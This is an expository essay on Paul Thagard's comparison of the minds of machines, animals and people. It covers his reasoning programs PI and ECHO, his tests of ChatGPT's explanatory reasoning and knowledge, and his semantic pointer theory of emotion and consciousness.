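# Paul Thagard on the Minds of Machines, Animals and People

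## How Bots and Beasts compares machines, animals and people

Paul Thagard is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies how people reason and builds computer programs that reason roughly as people do. He has worked mainly in cognitive science, which combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, anthropology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) to study the mind. His curriculum vitae also lists the philosophy of science and medicine and the philosophy of mind among his fields (Thagard, 2025). He studied at Saskatchewan, Cambridge and Toronto, wrote a doctoral thesis on explanation and scientific inference (1977), and took a master's degree in computer science in 1985, while already a philosophy professor. After posts in Michigan and at Princeton, he taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, from 1992 to 2016, and directed its cognitive science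 program for most of that time. The University of Waterloo (2022) also lists him as a founding member of its Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience. His books include *Induction* (1986, with John Holland, Keith Holyoak and Richard Nisbett), *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the textbook *Mind* (1996), *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000) and *Natural Philosophy* (2019).

In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard (2021) asks how computers and animals compare with human minds, and presents his answer as the first systematic comparison of all three. He first needs a way to decide whether a nonhuman has a particular mental capacity, since a driverless car and an octopus cannot simply tell us. He then needs a list of capacities to look for, so that he can judge the car and the octopus by the same criteria.

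### Attributing minds to nonhumans

Nobody can observe another creature's thoughts, so we have to infer them from its behaviour and, when available, knowledge of its nervous system. Thagard does this by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. He was already interested in this kind of reasoning in 1978, when his paper "The Best Explanation" examined the criteria scientists use to choose between theories.

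Philosophers have often preferred to argue for other minds by analogy. I know that I have a mind, and you resemble me, so you probably have one too. This argument weakens as the resemblance fades, and it generalizes from a single case. Inference to the best explanation does not have to start from self-observation. As the philosophical survey *Consciousness* explains, physicists accept electrons, which they do not directly observe, because electrons explain effects they do observe, and we may accept a conscious state for the same reason if it best explains what an animal does.

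Thagard calls his version the Attribution Procedure. One way to judge whether an explanation is the best is to use the four questions he gave for any claim about causes in an interview with Richard Marshall, in *Brains to Social Sciences*, with medicine and education as his examples: what evidence the hypothesis explains, what evidence is hard to reconcile with it, what alternative hypotheses could explain the same things, and whether a known mechanism connects the supposed cause to the effect.

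Almost the same questions apply to animals. Thagard's standard example of a clever animal is the chimpanzee that uses tools to gather food. Suppose a chimpanzee strips the leaves from a twig, pushes the twig into a termite mound and eats the insects that cling to it. One hypothesis is that the chimpanzee wants the termites, cannot reach them by hand, and solves the problem by preparing a tool. This explains why it strips the leaves before inserting the twig.

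Problem solving has at least two rival explanations. The whole sequence may be an instinct, or it may be a habit the chimpanzee learned through past rewards without understanding what the twig is for. A rigid instinct should produce much the same performance whatever the mound is like, so choosing a longer twig for a deeper hole counts against it. Habit is harder to rule out, because enough rewarded attempts can make almost any routine look purposeful. Competent behaviour in a new situation, or preparation for a future need, would help rule it out. Penguin Random House's description of *Bots and Beasts* credits chimpanzees with planning for the future. The chimpanzee's brain is also built much like ours, so it plausibly has a mechanism for problem solving. We should attribute problem solving to the chimpanzee if it still explains more of this evidence than instinct or habit does, and withhold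 it otherwise.

Good experiments are designed so that rival explanations predict different results. To test whether dogs get jealous, for instance, researchers had owners interact with a fake dog and with a fleece cylinder. The dogs pulled far less hard on the lead when the owner interacted with the cylinder, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Dogs Act Jealously Even When They Don’t See Their Rival*.

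Thagard uses the Attribution Procedure to avoid the mistakes of both romantics and killjoys, as he calls them. Romantics see a familiar expression on an animal's face and attribute a familiar thought to the animal without considering other explanations. Killjoys do consider a simpler explanation, but they accept it without checking whether it accounts for all the evidence. The procedure requires both to compare the rival explanations against all the evidence, which seems to me its chief merit.

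though the question about mechanisms is kinder to some candidates than to others. Mammals have brains like ours. An octopus has a very different nervous system, and a computer has none. A machine also faces a rival explanation that no animal does: if a virtual assistant apologises for a mistake, the likeliest reason is that engineers made it apologise.

### The twenty items

Thagard describes intelligence by examples, typical features and explanations rather than defining it, because he doubts that most concepts have strict definitions. He treats science the same way. He told Marshall that physics differs from astrology in a cluster of typical features, such as rigorously comparing theories with their alternatives, and that no single test of verification or falsification separates them.

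Applying that approach to intelligence, with people as the examples, leads fairly naturally to the twenty-item checklist. Twelve of the items are features, the things intelligent beings typically do, including problem solving, learning, decision making and creating. The other eight are mechanisms, which explain how intelligent beings do them. For Thagard, a mechanism is a combination of connected parts whose interactions produce regular changes, as the lungs, diaphragm and airways together produce breathing.

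Thagard (2026), in *AI Boom or Doom?*, the draft of his next book, names eight benchmarks of this kind:

- images, or mental pictures and their counterparts in the other senses
- concepts, which sort things into kinds
- rules, of the form "if this, then that"
- analogies, which carry a solution from one case to another
- emotions
- language
- intentional action
- consciousness

Thagard's list is deliberately much broader than an intelligence test. In *Policy Recommendations*, an extract from the last chapter of *Bots and Beasts*, he complains that psychologists have fixated on IQ and on *g*, the general factor they infer from the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. He thinks this focus favours linguistic and mathematical skill and neglects emotion and navigation. He also objects that correlations between test scores do not reveal what produces the scores, and that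 researchers who are content with correlations have little reason to look for mechanisms.

Because the features are typical, not compulsory, a machine or animal can lack several of them and still count as intelligent. Thagard can therefore tell Marshall that animals and computers are intelligent because they have most of the features and mechanisms, but that they are nowhere near as intelligent as people. Both claims can be true only if the items come in degrees, so his report cards, which rate a machine or animal on each item, have to record how well it does and not just whether it has the item at all.

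### The ratings

The machines on Thagard's list were among the best of their day: IBM's Watson, which beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011; DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself; virtual assistants such as Amazon's Alexa; and self-driving cars. Thagard recalls giving all the leading AI models low ratings on the eight benchmarks above and concluding that the gaps would take centuries to fill. He has since withdrawn that forecast.

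Thagard gives machines some credit despite their low ratings. A driverless car solves problems, because it finds its way around a city, and it learns, because experience improves its driving. On those two features it qualifies as intelligent by the same standard as an animal. It lacks most of the other features, and Thagard singles out consciousness, emotion and creativity as the human capacities that AI had yet to reach. Watson is a more awkward case, since it won a quiz game that depends on language, yet every leading system received a low rating for language. Thagard evidently required more for a high rating than correct answers to quiz questions.

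The animals were octopuses, dogs, dolphins, bees and chimpanzees. They too fall far short of people overall, according to Penguin Random House, but the gap varies. Chimpanzees rate well because they solve social problems as well as practical ones, and Thagard describes the mental capacities of the great apes as close to those of humans in many respects. Octopuses rate well on more solitary problem solving, such as opening a jar to get the food inside. Thagard also thinks the evidence supports consciousness, pain and emotion in many animals, so several kinds score on features where no machine of 2021 could.

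One advantage that Thagard says people have over chimpanzees is learning how to learn. A student who discovers, while studying French verbs, that testing herself works better than rereading can use the same method in chemistry. An animal or a machine that only gets better at its current task learns nothing comparable that it can apply to other tasks.

The advantage Thagard emphasizes most is recursion, the ability to embed thoughts within thoughts. For example, I can wonder whether you know that I am worried. Thagard told Marshall that recursion makes language possible and lets people think beyond what they perceive, and that the neural mechanisms behind it are at most about 100,000 years old. If the date is right, chimpanzees cannot have inherited those mechanisms from an ancestor they share with us, because the two lineages split millions of years earlier.

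Recursion is less convincing as an account of the difference between people and machines. For decades programmers have written procedures that call themselves, so computers have long been capable of embedding. Thagard would have to say that only the embedding of *thoughts* matters, and that Watson had no thoughts to embed. He may be right, but then Watson differs from us because it lacks thought, and recursion adds little to the explanation.

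Thagard says in the same interview that consciousness sometimes contributes to intelligence, but that recursion makes the real difference for humans. This is in tension with his checklist, which counts consciousness as a separate item, so a machine without it loses marks whether or not consciousness would have helped with the problem at hand.

### Does the checklist favour people?

Judging by the passages its publisher quotes, the book was well received, but publishers choose such passages to sell books, so they are poor evidence of what the reviewers thought was wrong. Brendan Shea (2022) reviewed it for *Teaching Philosophy*, and Penguin Random House reproduces that journal's praise for its "clear yet succinct explanations" and its recommendation to teachers of the philosophy of mind and of technology. *Essays in Philosophy* commends Thagard for explaining many features of a "multi-dimensional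 concept". If intelligence does have many dimensions, it is hard to say in what sense one creature can have more of it than another.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue against what they call the linear model, the view that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a single scale from less intelligent to more. Their main targets are the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to Thagard.

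On their account, a being is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. People do well in only a few of the many possible goals and environments. We cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and our working memory is tiny compared with a computer's. They question why the things our species happens to do well should be the standard for every other being, since we would do badly on a test based on what dolphins do well.

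Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is likely to be "strange intelligence". It may be superhuman at one task and very bad at another, and may mix brilliant performance with mistakes that few people would make. AlphaZero and the driverless car fit this description. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and an autonomous vehicle cannot play a move if you hold a chessboard up to its camera.

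Thagard agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about IQ, and a report card with twenty separate ratings makes sense if intelligence has no single scale. The problem arises when he moves from the separate ratings to a verdict, because the verdict can depend on how the ratings are weighted. On an invented report card with two items marked out of ten, a chimpanzee might get 8 for solving social problems and 1 for language, while Watson gets 1 and 7. The chimpanzee wins by 9 to 8 if the marks are added, but Watson wins by 15 to 10 if language counts double on the grounds that so much else depends on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that for any model that yields a precise score, there will be another, about equally plausible, that yields a very different one.

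Thagard has a good but partial reply, which is that he doesn't need to add up scores if people come first on *every* item. If a person scores 10 on both items in the example above, the person beats both the chimpanzee and Watson under any weights, provided that neither weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The claim that people surpassed the bots and beasts of 2021 could therefore hold without weights, but ranking the bots against the beasts would require them unless one group led the other on every item.

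But the reply works only for the items on the list. If Thagard added an item for mental arithmetic, or for navigating by echoes, people would no longer come first on everything. The argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of items, and Thagard chose them by looking at people. This worry is more serious for the eight mechanisms than for the twelve features. Almost any intelligent being would have to solve problems and learn somehow, but mental images, emotions and analogies are the means people use. A machine that reached the same solutions by other means would keep its marks for the features and lose them for the mechanisms. This possibility matters because Thagard himself now says that the new AI models use different representations and processes from those in human minds.

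One could defend the list by taking the book's opening question literally. If we want to know how machines and animals compare with the minds of people, then human minds are the right standard, even if a list based on dolphin minds would be different. I think this defence succeeds. It supports the conclusion that the machines and animals of 2021 were a long way from having minds like ours, but not Thagard's further claim that they were less intelligent in proportion.

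The distinction matters more now than it did in 2021, when people led comfortably on most items anyone would list. In the 2026 draft, Thagard writes that ChatGPT and its competitors are already smarter than you and me in many respects, and he plans to assess them, again using features and mechanisms. Because machines now lead on some items and people on others, he can no longer reach an overall verdict without deciding how much each item should count.

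## From Thagard's reasoning programs to ChatGPT

Thagard had been writing reasoning programs for almost 40 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had to specify the information each of his programs would use before it could form or judge hypotheses. ChatGPT did not require this, which helps to explain why it astonished him.

### Forming hypotheses

PI, short for "processes of induction", was the main program in Thagard's *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988). It stored concepts, such as *wave*, and if-then rules attached to them. At each step it checked only the rules attached to active concepts, so it did not have to search everything it had stored.

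*Discovering the Wave Theory of Sound* (Thagard and Holyoak, 1985) describes how PI reached a theory that the Roman architect Vitruvius had set out around the first century AD. Thagard and Holyoak asked PI to explain why sound reflects. The concept of reflection activated two rules, that water waves reflect and that rope waves reflect, and PI generalized from these that all waves reflect. It then supposed, by abduction, that an arbitrary sound was a wave, because the new rule would then explain why that sound reflects. Since the example could have been any sound, PI concluded that all sounds are waves.

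Finally, PI combined *sound* and *wave* into a new concept. Water waves spread across a flat surface, but sound spreads in every direction, so PI kept the expectation from sound. PI could also use rules about how balls behave to reach Democritus's rival theory that sound consists of particles. It rejected that theory because particles would not explain how sounds pass through each other with so little interference.

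This is a real chain of discovery, though Thagard and Holyoak had given PI the ideas that solve the problem. PI had far less to choose from than Vitruvius, who had to pick out waves from everything he knew about the world.

Thagard and the psychologist Holyoak also built models of analogy. Their program ACME matches the parts of one situation to the parts of another. To compare sound with water, it would set up a unit for each possible pairing, such as an echo with a ripple reflected by a harbour wall. Pairings that fit together strengthen each other, and pairings that would match one thing with two others weaken each other. A companion program, ARCS, uses a similar network to find a helpful analogy in memory.

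### Judging hypotheses

ECHO, which Thagard introduced in 1989, uses the same kind of network to choose between rival theories. It implements his theory of explanatory coherence, in which we accept the set of claims that best fit together by explaining evidence and avoiding contradiction. Each claim becomes a unit with an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). If one claim helps to explain another, ECHO joins them with an excitatory link, so that an accepted claim raises the other's activation. If two claims contradict each other or compete to explain the same fact, the link is inhibitory, and an accepted claim lowers the other's activation.

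Simpler explanations have an advantage because the links weaken when an explanation needs more hypotheses. A special unit whose activation is always 1 gives observations some support of their own, but ECHO can still reject an observation that fits badly with everything else.

The activations then change together, round after round, until they settle. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the rule. For a unit with activation a, decay d and net input n:

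- if n is above zero, new a = a(1 − d) + n(1 − a)
- otherwise, new a = a(1 − d) + n(a + 1)

A unit's net input is the sum of the activations of the units linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. Decay pulls every activation towards zero, and the factors (1 − a) and (a + 1) keep it between −1 and 1.

If you come home to find that the lamp doesn't work and the fridge is silent, a power cut (H1) would explain both facts, while a blown bulb (H2) would explain only the lamp. Thagard's usual settings are 0.04 for excitation, −0.06 for inhibition and 0.05 for decay. To keep the arithmetic short, both facts stay at an activation of 1 and both hypotheses start at 0.01. In the first round, the power cut's net input is 0.04 + 0.04 − (0.06 × 0.01) = 0.0794, which raises its activation to about 0.09. The blown bulb's net input is 0.0394, which raises its activation to about 0.05.

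Both hypotheses gain at first. The blown bulb peaks at about 0.18, but by then the power cut is strong enough to push it down. The power cut settles near 0.60 and the bulb near 0.07. If the power cut also explained a third fact, such as the neighbours' dark windows, it would settle near 0.71 and the bulb near −0.05, which counts as a mild rejection of the bulb hypothesis.

These results depend on the settings, so Thagard ran most of his major examples 1,000 times with different values. ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. Larger networks took no more rounds to settle than smaller ones.

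However, the network is not guaranteed to settle on the most coherent set of claims. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* objects that a method that only attempts a computation cannot explain how people achieve it. Thagard could fairly reply that people may not achieve it either, and that a model of human reasoning should be allowed to fail where people do.

A more serious limitation is that ECHO cannot work out that a power cut would silence a fridge. Its user has to specify which claims explain which. Thagard's simulation of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy contains 143 propositions, and a follower of Ptolemy might have entered different explanations and got a different winner. ECHO shows how to weigh explanations once we have them, but it relies on its user to recognize a good explanation.

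### Coherence or probability?

Bayesians would judge the same hypotheses by the theory of probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have the evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Thagard's main objection to calculating with probabilities is that we rarely have the numbers. A complete calculation for only 30 propositions would need more than a billion probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl reduced the burden with networks that record only which variables depend directly on which others. Even so, Thagard calculates that a Pearl network for the Copernicus case would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and that ECHO's links would supply 469 of them. Nobody has measured, for example, how likely an observation of Mars would be if four of Ptolemy's hypotheses were true and a fifth were false.

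Pearl agrees that nobody could store so many numbers, and offers simplified models of how causes combine. Thagard considers one of the efficient models and finds it unsuitable for ECHO's cases, because it assumes that an event is false if all its listed causes are false. But a Bayesian can reply that ECHO also uses numbers. Thagard chose 0.04 and −0.06 because networks tend to settle quickly with them, whereas even a rough probability estimates how likely something is.

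In the lamp example, ECHO strongly preferred the power cut because it had no information about how common power cuts and blown bulbs are. Fridges are silent about half the time anyway, so the two facts together are only twice as likely after a power cut as after a blown bulb. If bulbs blow ten times as often as the power fails, a blown bulb is still five times as likely to be the explanation. ECHO also made the hypotheses compete, although a bulb can blow on the day of a power cut. Thagard accepts that rival explanations may both be true, as when scientists debate whether a meteorite or a fall in sea level killed the dinosaurs, but thinks people normally treat them as competitors.

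Thagard addresses the problem of base rates by adding them to the network. In one of Pearl's examples, Mr. Holmes hears that his alarm has gone off and wonders whether a burglar or an earthquake triggered it. Thagard adds the local burglary rate as a further hypothesis, which explains both the crime statistics and, weakly, the burglary. This works, but it gives ECHO the kind of information that Bayesians had said it needed.

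The two sides are closer than they first appear. Thagard grants that ECHO could give a defective answer when we know all the probabilities, and he recommends probability for games of chance and coherence for social and scientific reasoning. He thinks probabilism suits "Eternal Beings", while the rest of us should rely on explanation. Because exact probabilities are scarce, it is reasonable not to demand them, but their scarcity doesn't justify ignoring the rough ones we have, such as that bulbs blow more often than the power fails.

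### The forecast and its withdrawal

Thagard predicted on page 90 of *Bots and Beasts* that AI's gaps would take centuries to fill, according to *Notes for Chapter 1* (2025), which accompanies the draft of his next book. "I have never been so wrong so fast," he writes in the draft.

ChatGPT works differently from PI and ECHO. It turns words into long lists of numbers, uses a procedure called attention to work out how much each word should affect the interpretation of the others, and predicts what comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters whenever a prediction fails, so programmers don't set them by hand. Thagard puts the number of parameters in GPT-4 at more than a trillion.

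Thagard suspects that something like explanatory coherence emerges from this training. If one document gives Toronto as the capital of Canada and thousands give Ottawa, the network outputs Ottawa, much as ECHO can reject a stray observation. He says testing this conjecture would be an excellent project. The example isn't enough to support it, because simply counting documents would also give Ottawa.

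Much of Thagard's case for ChatGPT rests on trials he ran himself, often in answer to a particular critic. In 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued in the *New York Times* that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because explanation requires a grasp of causes and of what would have happened otherwise. Their example was an apple that falls when you open your hand. When Thagard gave ChatGPT 4 this example, it answered that the apple falls because of gravity, that it would have stayed put if the hand had remained closed, and that it would not have fallen without gravity. His son Adam, an engineer, gave similar answers.

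So Chomsky was wrong about what these systems can produce. But the falling apple is perhaps the most familiar example in physics, and it appears many times in ChatGPT's training data, which includes much of the Web. We cannot tell from a correct answer whether ChatGPT worked out the consequences of removing gravity or had absorbed them from textbooks.

Thagard guarded more carefully against recall when he replied to Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist. In her experiments, young children learn that some objects, called blickets, set off a machine, and they identify blickets by that effect rather than by colour or shape. Gopnik and her colleagues reported that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, failed a version of the task, and argued that such models imitate well but do not innovate as small children do. Thagard changed "blicket" to "gooble" so that ChatGPT could not look up the answer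 in published papers. ChatGPT identified the gooble correctly and described how it had reasoned about what set off the machine. Thagard attributes LaMDA's failure to its age, and found that Google's newer Gemini also passes.

The new word prevents the model from finding the answer by name, but the model could still be recalling it. The machine, the objects and the misleading colours are unchanged, and networks of this kind are good at recognizing a familiar pattern under an unfamiliar word. A better test would change the task so that the published answer becomes wrong, for instance by making the machine respond only to two objects together, or to everything except goobles. It would also need many versions, scored by a rule fixed in advance. Thagard's trial shows that Gopnik's result no longer held for the models of his day, but one success cannot show how often they would succeed.

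Thagard's broadest tests are in "Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?", a 2025 chapter for Springer Nature that proposes benchmarks for abductive reasoning. He reports that ChatGPT is excellent at choosing the best of several competing theories in more than 20 domains. For example, it chooses human energy consumption over random fluctuation as an explanation of global warming. Here too the right answer is in the training data, since climate scientists settled the matter long ago. ChatGPT may simply be repeating the accepted answer, whereas ECHO had to calculate which theory was better from the explanations its user supplied.

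Other researchers have also had trouble measuring abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, finds that the benchmarks are mostly static and narrow, and do too little to separate generating hypotheses from choosing between them. A model might be good at only one of these. Despite their limits, PI and ECHO treated the two tasks separately.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that generative AI cannot capture the common sense of a toddler, who knows, for example, how containers work. Thagard replies that Marcus identifies real weaknesses but generalizes too far from models that keep improving. He asked xAI's Grok 3 how many elephants would fit in an Olympic pool and judged the answer sound. But Marcus's complaint is about questions easy enough for a toddler, and this is not one of them. Critics of this kind expect models to get many things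 right and then fail at something easy, so a single success does nothing to disprove their view.

The philosopher John Searle's objection to machine understanding would apply however well the machine performed. Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them. He concluded that a computer running a program does not understand the symbols it manipulates either. Thagard answers that ChatGPT is far more than a table of rules, that its words get some of their meaning from their relations to other words, and that robots will soon connect it to the world directly.

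The first of these points does not answer Searle, who allowed the program to be as complicated as you like. Searle had also considered robots in 1980, and replied that signals from a camera would reach the person in the room as just more symbols. Thagard's stronger argument is that much of our own knowledge is second-hand. He has never been to India and understands the Taj Mahal from reading about it, as ChatGPT might. But he has seen other buildings, and ChatGPT had no such experience to draw on. He can still say that understanding comes in degrees, and that we should attribute some of it to ChatGPT if that best explains how it connects ideas and applies them to new cases. Understanding would have to explain this better than recall, which was also the rival explanation in the case of the goobles.

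### Does ChatGPT know anything?

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as true, justified belief. Thagard thinks this is too narrow because it leaves out knowing how to milk a cow and knowing what milk tastes like. As with intelligence, he replaces the definition with examples, typical features and explanations. The typical features of knowledge are mental representations, a rough match with the world, justification through reliable and coherent processes, and social influences such as testimony.

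ChatGPT does well enough on most of these. Its networks represent things, its answers usually match the world, and nearly everything it has learned is a sort of testimony. It is weak on knowing how, since it can explain how to milk a cow but cannot milk one. Thagard also denies that knowledge requires consciousness. He concludes that ChatGPT is "at least somewhat capable of knowledge".

Reliability is the main difficulty. Thagard cites estimates that between 5 and 20% of ChatGPT's answers are wrong, and another that puts the figure at about 3%. He finds 3% "pretty good" but considers an error rate of 20% too high for knowledge, and he expects newer models to move towards the lower figure. His own experience supports this expectation. ChatGPT 4 invented a pet dog for him and described its influence on his philosophy, whereas a later model, o1, answered that there was no published record of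 his owning a pet.

The estimates are old, coming from a 2023 *New York Times* report cited in *Notes for Chapter 1*, and any single figure depends on the questions asked. Thagard expects ChatGPT to be nearly perfect on capital cities, but it would do much worse on obscure people. He judges human beings more sensibly. Donald Trump made over 30,000 false or misleading claims in his first term, by the *Washington Post*'s count, but Thagard concludes only that Trump is unreliable where his interests and ideology are involved, not that he knows nothing. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could know geography but not biography, whatever its average accuracy.

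The number of errors also depends on how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on the other 20, which is too unreliable for Thagard. The other responds "I don't know" to 17 of them and gives only three wrong answers, which he would accept. A model could therefore meet his standard by guessing less, without learning any new facts. Thagard suggests that further progress might require training models to admit uncertainty instead of guessing.

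Thagard can know from Wikipedia that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because someone familiar with the country entered it and others checked it. Nobody can trace even a reliable ChatGPT answer back in this way, because ChatGPT blends its sources into billions of parameters. Thagard suggests that we may have to revise our standards of justification. A good record of accuracy is probably enough for capital cities, but we would want to examine the reasons for a disputed theory. Thagard rightly says that we can evaluate the reasons ChatGPT offers, even if they did not produce its choice of theory.

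### Creativity and discovery

Thagard describes creative work as novel, surprising and valuable, and sees no reason to think that ChatGPT merely imitates. He ends the draft's chapter on knowledge by asking how long it will be before the best scientists are computer models. He points out that an AI model can already do AI research by generating new hypotheses and testing them with computational experiments. *Notes for Chapter 1* cites the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI.

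Original research is a better test of creativity than the apple or the goobles, because a model cannot recall the answer to a question that nobody has answered. If it reaches a correct answer, it must have used more than memory. If the answer also surprised experts and was useful to them, it would be creative by Thagard's own description.

Mathematics suits this test because a computer can check a proof line by line. Thagard says that ChatGPT is good at proving theorems, but his example, a proof that there is no largest integer, could come from any textbook. He admits that we cannot know whether ChatGPT states the theorem because of the proof or because of its training. This would matter less with a new theorem, since a valid proof justifies its conclusion however the model found it.

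Proofs are not explanations, however. Choosing between rival hypotheses about the world requires evidence that someone has to collect. In AI research, a model can gather much of that evidence by running experiments on a computer. Most other sciences also require work with instruments and in laboratories, which Thagard thinks robots are already beginning to do.

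## Whether machines and animals can feel

Thagard doesn't think knowledge requires consciousness, so he can credit ChatGPT with some knowledge while denying that it feels anything. He thinks many animals have pains and emotions, even though they can't answer the questions ChatGPT can. He bases this distinction on his account of how brains produce feelings, which grew out of a more general theory of thinking.

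### Thinking as computation

Thagard holds that thinking consists of mental representations and computational procedures that operate on them, a view he calls the computational-representational understanding of mind. A representation stands for something, as a mental map stands for the streets around your home. A procedure uses the representation, as when you search that map for a way round a closed road. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Cognitive Science* (1996, last revised 2023), Thagard compares representations to a program's data structures and procedures to its algorithms.

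Thagard treats the view as a conjecture that might be wrong, and he lists what critics say it leaves out, including emotion, consciousness, the body, the physical world and other people. In *Just what is cognitive science anyway* (2016), a hostile reviewer of his textbook *Mind* adds the brain to this list and calls the neglect of how neurons carry out thought a "very serious defect".

Thagard's fullest answer is his *Treatise on Mind and Society*, three books published in 2019 (*Brain-Mind*, *Mind-Society* and *Natural Philosophy*). He keeps representation and computation, but explains the mind by mechanisms at four levels: molecular, neural, mental and social. For example, when a student forgets her lines in a play, the audience laughs (social), she decides that she has failed (mental), patterns of firing in her brain carry that judgement (neural), and stress hormones flood her body (molecular).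 Changes at lower levels also cause changes at higher ones. The hormones make her heart pound, she notices and panics, and the audience falls silent.

The explanation now includes hormones and audiences, which partly answers the critics. But it does not show how the levels interact, only that they do. To show how, Thagard needed a model detailed enough to run on a computer.

### From firing neurons to love and fear

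Thagard and three colleagues present their account of emotion in *The semantic pointer theory of emotion* (Kajić, Schröder et al., 2019), which starts with the single neuron. If a neuron can either fire or rest at each of 100 moments in a second, it has 2^100 possible firing patterns, a number with 31 digits. A group of neurons has far more, enough for different patterns to stand for a leg, a cat or a rapid heartbeat.

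The brain then has to combine, or bind, these patterns. Adding them would not work, because black, white, cat and dog have the same sum whichever animal is the black one. The model instead uses circular convolution, which the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith had made central to his theory of the brain. If a and b are lists of n numbers that describe two patterns, item j of the combined list c is:

c_j = the sum of a_k × b_(j−k), for k from 0 to n − 1

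The subscripts wrap around, so −1 means the last item. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4) combine into (1×3 + 2×4, 1×4 + 2×3), or (11, 10). When the lists are long, the result resembles neither of them, but a network can use the result and one list to recover a rough copy of the other.

The combined pattern is a semantic pointer, a compressed pattern of firing that points back to the sights, sounds and sensations that went into it. The brain can then bind semantic pointers to each other, so that *cat*, *eat* and *mice* become the thought that cats eat mice.

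On this theory, an emotion is also a semantic pointer. Suppose you are falling in love with Pat. Your brain binds Pat's face and voice into one pattern, and your racing heart, quick breathing and changing hormones into another. A third pattern represents your sense that Pat meets your needs, which is influenced by what your culture expects of lovers. Your brain then binds all three into a single pattern, which you feel as love. In *Emotional Change*, Thagard, Larocque and Kajić (2023) use the same components to explain how psychotherapy works. If anxiety combines a situation, an appraisal and a bodily reaction, changing any of them could relieve it.

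The computer model POEM has about 300,000 simulated neurons. When the researchers gave it the pattern for a snake, its strongest responses were anxiety, fear, shame and stress. When they added the pattern for glass, the two patterns together activated the one for *zoo*, and POEM's response changed to love, joy, happiness, pride and pleasure. A signal that the body was smiling produced happiness, and a signal that it was frowning produced hate, irritation and anger.

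So one mechanism can produce quick reactions, second thoughts and the influence of the body. The results are less impressive as predictions. POEM picks emotions using people's own ratings of how good, powerful and active things are, so the researchers had supplied much of the answer. It also produced shame as a response to meeting a snake, which few people feel. POEM has no face, so its smile was just another list of numbers, and Thagard's view of machines depends partly on whether a real body would have made a difference.

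### How a feeling becomes conscious

Most of what the brain represents never reaches awareness. In 2014, Thagard and Terrence Stewart proposed that a semantic pointer becomes conscious when it is active enough and outcompetes other semantic pointers. *Thagard’s Neural Representation, Binding, Coherence, Competition*, on the website Closer to Truth, describes both this theory and its later revision.

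Suppose you are reading a novel when a tooth begins to ache. Neurons represent the damage, and your brain binds that signal with its location, your dislike of it and your worry about the dentist. As the combined pattern grows more active, it suppresses the patterns for the story, and your attention shifts to the tooth. How the pain feels depends on what is in the combined pattern, so a toothache feels different from a burn.

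In *Dreams, Jokes, and Songs*, Thagard (2025) adds coherence as a fourth brain mechanism, alongside representation, binding and competition. Patterns that fit together strengthen each other, as compatible claims do in ECHO, and settle into a stable experience. In a toothache, for example, the ache, the swollen gum and the memory of biting on a cherry stone become parts of one problem. The 2014 theory already relied on compatible patterns supporting each other, so the revision mostly names something already in the theory. Thagard has changed the theory's range much more, and now uses it to explain dreams, humour, music, religious awe and the sense of time.

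Thagard still has to explain why winning the competition should feel like anything, since we can apparently imagine a brain in which the toothache pattern wins and sends its owner to the dentist without hurting. In 2022 he wrote that neuroscience had no account of how neurons generate consciousness, but by 2025 he thought the mystery would disappear once we understood how brains build consciousness. His best defence is inference to the best explanation. If the four mechanisms explain why experiences start, stop, merge and change better than any rival theory does, we have good reason to identify experiences with those processes, as we identify lightning with an electrical discharge.

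However, this defence raises a problem about computers. Thagard and Stewart simulated how consciousness starts, stops and shifts from one content to another, yet Thagard holds that no current computer is conscious. Either the simulations were too simple, or the mechanisms produce feelings only when real neurons carry them out.

### Bacteria, fish and dogs

Thagard denies that bacteria and plants are conscious. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from some poisons, but the chemical sensors that control its movement explain this well enough without desire or dislike. It also has no neurons with which to represent or bind anything.

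It is harder to tell whether fish feel pain. A fish with an injured lip might stop eating, rub the lip on gravel, and go back to normal after a dose of painkiller. It may have been in pain, or the injury may have set off a reflex that the drug blocked. It would be stronger evidence of pain if the fish left its favourite part of the tank to reach water containing the painkiller, because a simple reflex would not explain why it gave up one thing it wanted for another.

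Sceptics about fish pain point out that fish lack the layered cortex that is active when people are in pain. Thagard's theory offers a reply, because his four mechanisms require groups of neurons that can perform certain operations, and he does not tie them to a single brain region.

Thagard suggests that consciousness began when animals such as fish had brains large enough to combine thoughts. This requires binding, but not recursion, which he thinks only humans developed. A fish could bind the sight of a hook with pain in its mouth without being able to wonder what another fish knows about hooks.

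The suggestion connects the origin of consciousness to a definite mechanism, but it leaves open how large a brain must be. POEM binds patterns with 300,000 simulated neurons, and a honeybee has roughly a million real ones. If binding were enough for consciousness, bees could be conscious, and so could small-brained animals that lived before fish. Perhaps coherence and competition require many more neurons than binding does. The claim about fish is a reasonable guess until someone works out how many are needed.

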